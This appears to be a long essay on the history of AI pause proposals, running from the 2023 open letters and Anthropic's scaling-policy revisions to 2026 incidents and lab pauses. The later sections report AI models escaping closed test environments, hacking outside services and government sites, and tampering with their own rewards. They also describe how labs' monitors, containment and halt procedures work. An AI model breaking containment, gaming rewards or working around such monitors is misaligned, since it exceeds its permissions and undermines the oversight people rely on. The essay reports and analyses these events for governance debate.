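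Unlike the signers of the Asilomar principles, NeurIPS could penalise researchers by rejecting their papers, and researchers' careers depend on publishing there. In 2020 the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds, so most authors only had to spend time writing a few extra paragraphs. The rule's effect on their choice of projects is harder to judge, because there is no count of the papers people decided not to write.

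The compulsory statement lasted one year. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist, still in use in 2025, which asks among other things whether the authors have discussed possible harmful effects. Authors may answer no, and that alone is not a reason to reject the paper. The conference kept its ethics reviewers, but they see a paper only after the authors have finished the research and, often, put the paper online.

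## The public letters of 2023 and 2025 and the commitments companies made instead

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable successor to GPT-3. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar principles, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of researchers signed it, but the leading companies did not agree to stop. Over the following years the companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, made voluntary commitments to governments, and wrote policies promising to stop if their models became too dangerous.

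### What the March 2023 letter asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several charities. The signers wanted all laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Under the proposal, companies could keep selling and improving their existing systems, and most AI research could continue. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the request concerned "a very small pool of actors".

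The request was therefore narrow, like the biologists' request of 1974, but its scope was less clear. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher, told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The organisers answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good measure of a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but they did not name one. OpenAI had kept the amount used to train GPT-4 secret, so a rival that wanted to comply could only guess the limit.

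The signers also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they had not explained how anyone would verify it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later suggested starting with the hardware in an interview for *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said that only a few companies make the chips, and that the largest computing centres use so much power that satellites can detect them. This would help inspectors find the computers, but they would still need a way to learn what a company was training on them.

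Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Any system that followed the rules should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wanted governments to create AI regulators, track large computing centres, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. The organisers admitted that all this would take longer than six months. They did not say whether training should resume after the pause if the rules were unfinished.

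OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signers replied, "We agree. That point is now." They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly.

The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Bart Selman, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Benjamin Kuipers, who in 1976 had tried to restate Weizenbaum's concerns more calmly, also signed. Some of the early names were false because the letter had spread on social media before the institute was ready, and people had maliciously added other people's names.

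Most of the people who could have carried out the pause did not sign the 2023 letter. At least three DeepMind researchers and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not. By contrast, Cohen and Boyer had signed the biologists' letter of 1974.

### Too little, or the wrong danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he predicted that a superhumanly intelligent AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and warned that a laboratory might cross that threshold without noticing. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its abilities at the time, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He argued that researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because nobody would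 be alive to correct a mistake. He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none but saw no plan that it would make possible.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. After some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant conventional attacks on a country that might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

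In 2008 he had argued that giving up a technology usually requires unanimity, and that unanimity is impossible. His 2023 proposal does not need unanimity, because a strong enough coalition could impose the ban by force on countries that refused it. He did not expect this to happen. The case for airstrikes also depends on his near-certainty that everyone would otherwise die. Someone who put the chance at a few per cent might well support a pause, but would find it much harder to justify bombing a data centre.

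Other critics thought the letter concentrated on the wrong danger. The organisers had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, as evidence for their concern. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), accusing the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. They wrote that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and answer for their products, and a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists.

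The institute replied that people could work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported European legislation on existing systems. The letter was also less one-sided than these critics claimed, since its signers mentioned propaganda and lost jobs and asked for synthetic media to be labelled. But Gebru and colleagues were right that the pause itself would not have helped artists or workers harmed by existing products, which would have stayed on the market. That is a reason to want other measures too, but it counts against a pause only if campaigning for one draws effort away from them, and the critics gave no evidence that it did.

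### Whether a pause would work

Andrew Ng, who had served on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, called the moratorium "a terrible idea", according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that letting them stop technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. Ng and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the pause together in an online discussion. In *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, Ng summarised their view that the feared harms were unrealistic and that a pause would delay valuable innovations while doing little good. Bill Gates and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

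The signers had partly conceded the point about enforcement by asking governments to step in if the companies refused. The legitimacy of such intervention remained in dispute. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* contrasts a government moratorium with the right of companies and universities to set their own pace. Tegmark answered that governments already intervene in other fields, since drug companies must convince a regulator that a medicine is safe before they sell it. When his interviewer objected that a dangerous AI would already exist by the time anyone tested it, he pointed to research on dangerous viruses, where governments regulate the experiments as well as the products.

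Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* raises the broader objection that people advance through trial and error and will do so with AI. This describes well how engineers made aircraft and medicines safer, but the objection fails if a single error could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believed.

Some people who took the danger seriously thought a pause could make it worse, or that 2023 was too early for one. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would harm safety research by confining researchers to models like GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause" that would begin just before someone built dangerous AI, when researchers would have the most advanced models to experiment on. Its length would depend on how far the leading laboratories were ahead of their rivals. With a two-year lead, they could stop for almost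 two years and still be ahead. But they would have to start the pause at the right moment, and Yudkowsky had warned that a laboratory might not recognise it.

Other opponents repeated the race argument. The investor Daniel Petre asked whether anyone really thought that China or Russia would stop if the American companies did. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted the United States to speed up instead. The institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. Tegmark called the problem of China "overhyped". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to stop any company from building a machine that might overthrow the party, and pointed out that China had restrained its technology companies more than America had.

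It is hard to answer both these critics and Yudkowsky. A six-month pause would have given rivals little advantage, but it would also have given researchers little time to solve anything. A pause of several years would need China to take part. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, acknowledged this in September 2023 when he told Axios that it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role in Britain's coming summit on AI safety (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

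### What the laboratories did in the six months

No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI came closest to what the signers wanted, though it had not agreed to their request. At an event at MIT in April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE (2023)). He told the US Senate the same under oath in May, as recorded in *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, and said that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months. The signers had asked for a verifiable pause, but outsiders had only Altman's word that OpenAI was not training GPT-5.

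Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. In December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, so Google was very probably training the kind of system that the letter covered. Anthropic and Meta both released new models in July. Neither model was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so the releases do not show that either company trained a system the letter covered.

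Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, was preparing to compete in AI himself. In April, Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project* reported that he had bought the chips for his social media company. He had also begun hiring a team to build a rival to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Elon Musk buys 10,000 GPUs for Twitter AI project*. Buying chips does not breach a pause on training, but it suggests he did not expect a long one.

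When the six months were over, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted people to be able to discuss slowing down without fear of being called scaremongers.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, listed hearings in Congress, meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law as signs of progress in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), although the letter was only one possible cause. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the signers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with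 the developers they needed to persuade.

The letter's failure is weaker evidence about self-governance than it first appears. The organisers did not expect to get the pause they asked for, the leaders of the companies they asked had not signed, and outsiders could not measure the proposed limit.

### The extinction statement and the promises to governments

The leaders of the main laboratories did sign the next public statement. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, published a single 22-word sentence, which Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reproduces. The signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from A.I." should be a global priority, alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, though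 Hinton had not signed the March letter.

Fortune observed that Altman had criticised the earlier letter for lacking nuance, then signed a one-sentence statement that had hardly any. Signing it did not commit anyone to do anything, so people who wanted to ban large training runs could sign alongside people who thought the safest course was for their own company to build the technology first. The statement made it harder for companies to dismiss the danger as something only outsiders feared, which is how some members of the 2009 panel had seen the danger.

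In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks. They also said they would protect unreleased models from theft and develop ways to mark material made by AI. They did not promise to limit training, and Aguirre told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

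In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that followed Britain's, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks setting thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This conditional commitment to stop covered much of the industry, including Zhipu AI from China, the country that opponents of a pause most often mentioned. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had reached them, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

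### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026

The Seoul commitments resembled a policy that Anthropic had adopted in September 2023. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, and it soon became one of the leading developers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used "AI Safety Levels", named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The idea is close to the graded containment that biologists agreed at Asilomar in 1975:

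1. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people with modest expertise to make biological weapons.
2. A model that reaches a stated threshold needs the next level of safeguards against misuse and theft.
3. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic stops until they are.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording of the last step, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May.

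Anthropic revised the policy eight times in less than three years. The changes are listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Promise to stop | Related changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Longer interval between full tests; a model's ability to copy itself and survive alone no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
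| 2.1, March 2025 | Kept | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Kept | Required security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Published safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same, with a note that Anthropic may always choose to pause | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
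| 3.2, April 2026 | Same | The trust that oversees Anthropic can request outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Same | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

The early revisions kept the promise but relaxed some of the procedures around it. In 2024, Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six, explaining that the shorter interval had made its staff rush. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but no outside body was responsible for checking that judgement.

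In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time. That same month it narrowed the level's security requirements, so the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that amateurs who wanted help with a weapon were more likely to trick the public version into helping than to obtain a stolen copy. This is plausible, but Anthropic was in a poor position to judge it alone, because it was relaxing a rule just as it had to start following it.

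Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The company removed this commitment nine months later.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic gave its reasons when it published Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) describes three problems.

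The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. It had expected that clear evidence of danger would persuade them to require everyone to adopt safeguards, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

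The third problem was that Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the higher levels without help, although it had met the third level alone "at reasonable costs". It cited a RAND report, which found that protecting a model against the most capable national intelligence services was "currently not possible". The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

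These reasons rested on the race argument. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the result could be "a world that is less safe". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition".

The new policy requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

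- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all the others with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

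Neither situation covers the case people worry about most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that case, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. Anthropic also asks for "strong evidence" about every competitor and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

The July revision narrowed the commitment further. Anthropic decided that the doubling test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant, because progress would probably continue at the same rate. That forecast is reasonable, but under this rule the company could depend heavily on AI researchers before its promises to delay took effect.

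In place of the old promise, Anthropic has to publish a report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the argument relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the company's board and the trust that oversees it must approve the report. The reports give outsiders more to criticise than they had before, but do not oblige Anthropic to stop if the critics are right.

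Supporters and critics of the change disagreed about how firm the old promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

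That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic says the promise made it build better filters against weapons research. The company kept the promise while the safeguards were manageable and dropped it before reaching the levels at which a long pause was most likely. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

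Version 3.4 was still in force in early December 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). By then the company had chosen to pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive still considered stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

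### The call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

Four months before Anthropic withdrew its promise, the Future of Life Institute published another appeal. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

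| | March 2023 letter | May 2023 statement | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| End of the restriction | After at least six months | No restriction | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
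| Heads of leading laboratories | Did not sign | Several signed | Did not sign |

The prohibition on superintelligence could last for decades, or for ever if scientists never agreed, but it would have required less of companies in 2025 than the earlier letter had in 2023. GPT-4 already existed in 2023, so a company planning a larger model could expect the pause to apply to it. Nobody had built a superintelligence by 2025, so a company could train its next few models while maintaining that none of them would be one. The signers gave no test for when a project had gone too far. If Yudkowsky was right that a laboratory could build a superintelligence without realizing it, a ban without such a test might take effect too late.

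This vagueness about the near future may have helped attract signers who would not have agreed on a particular limit. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The signers included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and the two most cited scientists of all time. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Wozniak, Bengio and Russell had also signed in March 2023. Musk, who by then ran his own AI company, had not signed when the statement appeared.

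The 2025 statement's condition of public support was new. In 2023 the signers had written that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, but they had left the safety rules to laboratories and experts. Under the 2025 statement, the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. Alexander Capron had made much the same demand of the biologists at Asilomar in 1975. The 2025 signers did not say how anyone would measure public support, or whether one country's consent would be enough. A prohibition normally needs a government to enforce it, and unlike in 2023, the signers did not ask the laboratories to stop voluntarily first.

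## Training pauses and calls for a slowdown in 2026

No leading company paused its training when outsiders asked for a pause in 2023. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided to stop some training after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI stopped again in September, and by then the heads of both companies were calling for the whole industry to slow down.

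### OpenAI's first pause

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

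OpenAI was also worried about Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the hack. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then slowed Astra's development. Its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had adopted in 2023, required this in such cases until the company had the right safeguards.

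OpenAI described the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, often while using software tools, so it has chances to act outside the task. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold after the two weeks, as did many jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

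Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The newsletter mtslive contrasts it with GPT-2 in 2019 and with GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for seven months. In those cases OpenAI delayed a release but did not restrict further training or its own use of the model.

During the slowdown, OpenAI moved riskier work into more strongly isolated environments and cut more of it off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had focused on the work it thought most dangerous. Automatic detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.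 A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI wrote that the security work had also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the hack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment (that its models behave as intended) before it started the largest run. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, and nobody outside the company had to approve the restart. The pause may also have delayed its products very little. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), by 11 September, five weeks after the warning about Astra, customers were using the model so heavily that OpenAI was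 short of computing power.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had also stopped some training, but disclosed this only on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during several outside security tests. In response, the company suspended its "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, along with the tools and rewards used to train a model on them. Anthropic also paused security tests of unreleased models. Most of this work had resumed by the announcement, though some environments still needed human review.

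Anthropic disclosed two earlier interruptions in the same post. In February it had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April it had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that managed them. Staff found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated those only after fixing them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

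It then tested whether such faults could explain the summer's incidents. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then put it into simulations based partly on the incidents at both companies. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated computers and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

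The experiment gives some support to the view that a short pause can be useful, because engineers can repair faulty environments in weeks. In 2023 Yudkowsky saw no plan that a six-month pause would make possible. But Anthropic acknowledges that cheating in training is not the only cause of misbehaviour, and that its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty environments. Fixing these faults also does not ensure that a superhuman machine would be safe, which was Yudkowsky's concern.

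*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incidents. The companies do not appear to have coordinated their pauses. A laboratory that learns of a rival's pause only afterwards cannot count on it when deciding whether to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

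### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July, many of the companies' own employees called for something like this in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. In the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signers wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. The Decoder highlights their point that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating do not yet exist.

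The signers asked the US government to help build those tools so that people could slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause.

A copy of the list saved that evening by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous:

| Employer | Signers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
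| Others | 18 |

The statement's signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Most of the people able to carry out a pause had not signed the 2023 letter asking for one. Many of them signed this time, but the request was easier to accept because they could support having a way to pause without thinking it should be used yet.

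The letter may have encouraged the summer's pauses, and some people in the industry credited it with them, but it cannot have caused them all. Anthropic had frozen its training environments in April, and OpenAI restricted its models as soon as it learned of the Hugging Face hack.

### Amodei's essay

Siddiqui reports that in early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. On 12 September Amodei published a proposal for slowing the whole field.

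In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. He expects AI to bring benefits including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also warns of losing control of AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Anthropic had tried to address these dangers through what Amodei called a "race to the top", in which it would succeed commercially while building carefully, so that competitors would copy its precautions. He now considers this insufficient, and writes that AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

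He was not asking companies to stop. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote. He still believed that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He therefore still accepted the race argument as a reason to continue, but rejected it as a reason to go at full speed. Yudkowsky had likewise thought in 2008 that slowing a technology was more feasible than stopping it.

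Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, summarises the plan in three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside the leading companies, with the same access as employees.
2. AI companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another.
3. Countries eventually reach a global agreement that includes China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever others did. This step could provide a way to tell whether a company was holding back, which the organisers of the 2023 letter had left out. If evaluators can see what a laboratory is training, its rivals have better grounds for trusting it. But evaluators who may only observe and report cannot slow anything down. Companies would begin to give something up at the second step, and how much they could give up would depend on how far ahead of China they were.

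Altman replied within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called the independent evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Musk had begun competing in AI soon after signing the 2023 letter, so his agreement is weak evidence about what he would do.

The employees had asked the government to help build a way to slow AI development. President Trump rejected the idea and on 14 September called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Later that month he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on keeping AI safe. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

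### OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. OpenAI made this decision itself, as it had in the summer, and apparently no rival stopped with it.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents in which its models had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Some headlines therefore linked the pause to those websites. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September and reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services ran as usual. In that incident, the company's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and it reached human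 reviewers within another three. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones but stopped more of its work than in August.

It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. It placed two independent blocks on the route the model had used. It abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour.

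On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI admitted that nobody could yet make such documents as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, and treated a full safety case as something to work towards.

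Training resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards that now applied. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually try to find ways out of the containment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitors automatically stop a job if they detect a model has reached the internet. When staff order a halt, a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

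Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on the hour that the August procedure might have allowed, but the two figures measure different things. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide. Wiener raised the same objection to relying on an off switch in 1960.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
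| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments; security tests of unreleased models | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their use with tools |
| Length | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Several weeks; longer for some environments | Eleven days |
| When the public learned of it | After the two weeks | After most work had resumed | Five days after it began |
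| Who decided when to restart | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

### Resignations and fears inside the companies

Some of the people closest to the work thought these measures fell far short. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk. Someone with both views could reasonably allow today's training and still want a firm rule for stopping later.

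By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left as well. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the public letters of 2023 and 2025, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. One reason to stay is Wiener's fear, from 1948, that the work would be left to the least responsible engineers. In September 2026 OpenAI's monitors and reviewers caught the escape within minutes, and the company would presumably have taken longer without staff who cared about safety. But careful people also make a company more capable and improve its reputation.

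The effect of researchers quitting probably depends a good deal on how many leave. A company can replace one researcher, so a single departure mostly serves to warn the public. If all 330 of OpenAI's early signers had left together, they might have caused a slowdown themselves. The mass protest against Project Maven worked at Google in 2018, but Google could give up that contract and keep its main business.

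In late November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others said training should stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

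OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The summer's incidents support this last point, because most of the trouble came from models that companies were still testing. A company that kept training in secret could satisfy people worried about customers misusing its models without reducing the risk of losing control of them. Outsiders would also find it harder to know what the company had built.

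### The antitrust obstacle

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within one company, which means repeatedly choosing safety over speed, and pacing across the field, which means coordinating so that the least careful competitor doesn't set the pace. Competition law becomes a problem for the second kind.

A company may generally slow its own research for any reason. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and customers could argue that an agreement to develop AI more slowly had deprived them of better products. Safety concerns may not be enough to justify such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition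 itself was bad for safety.

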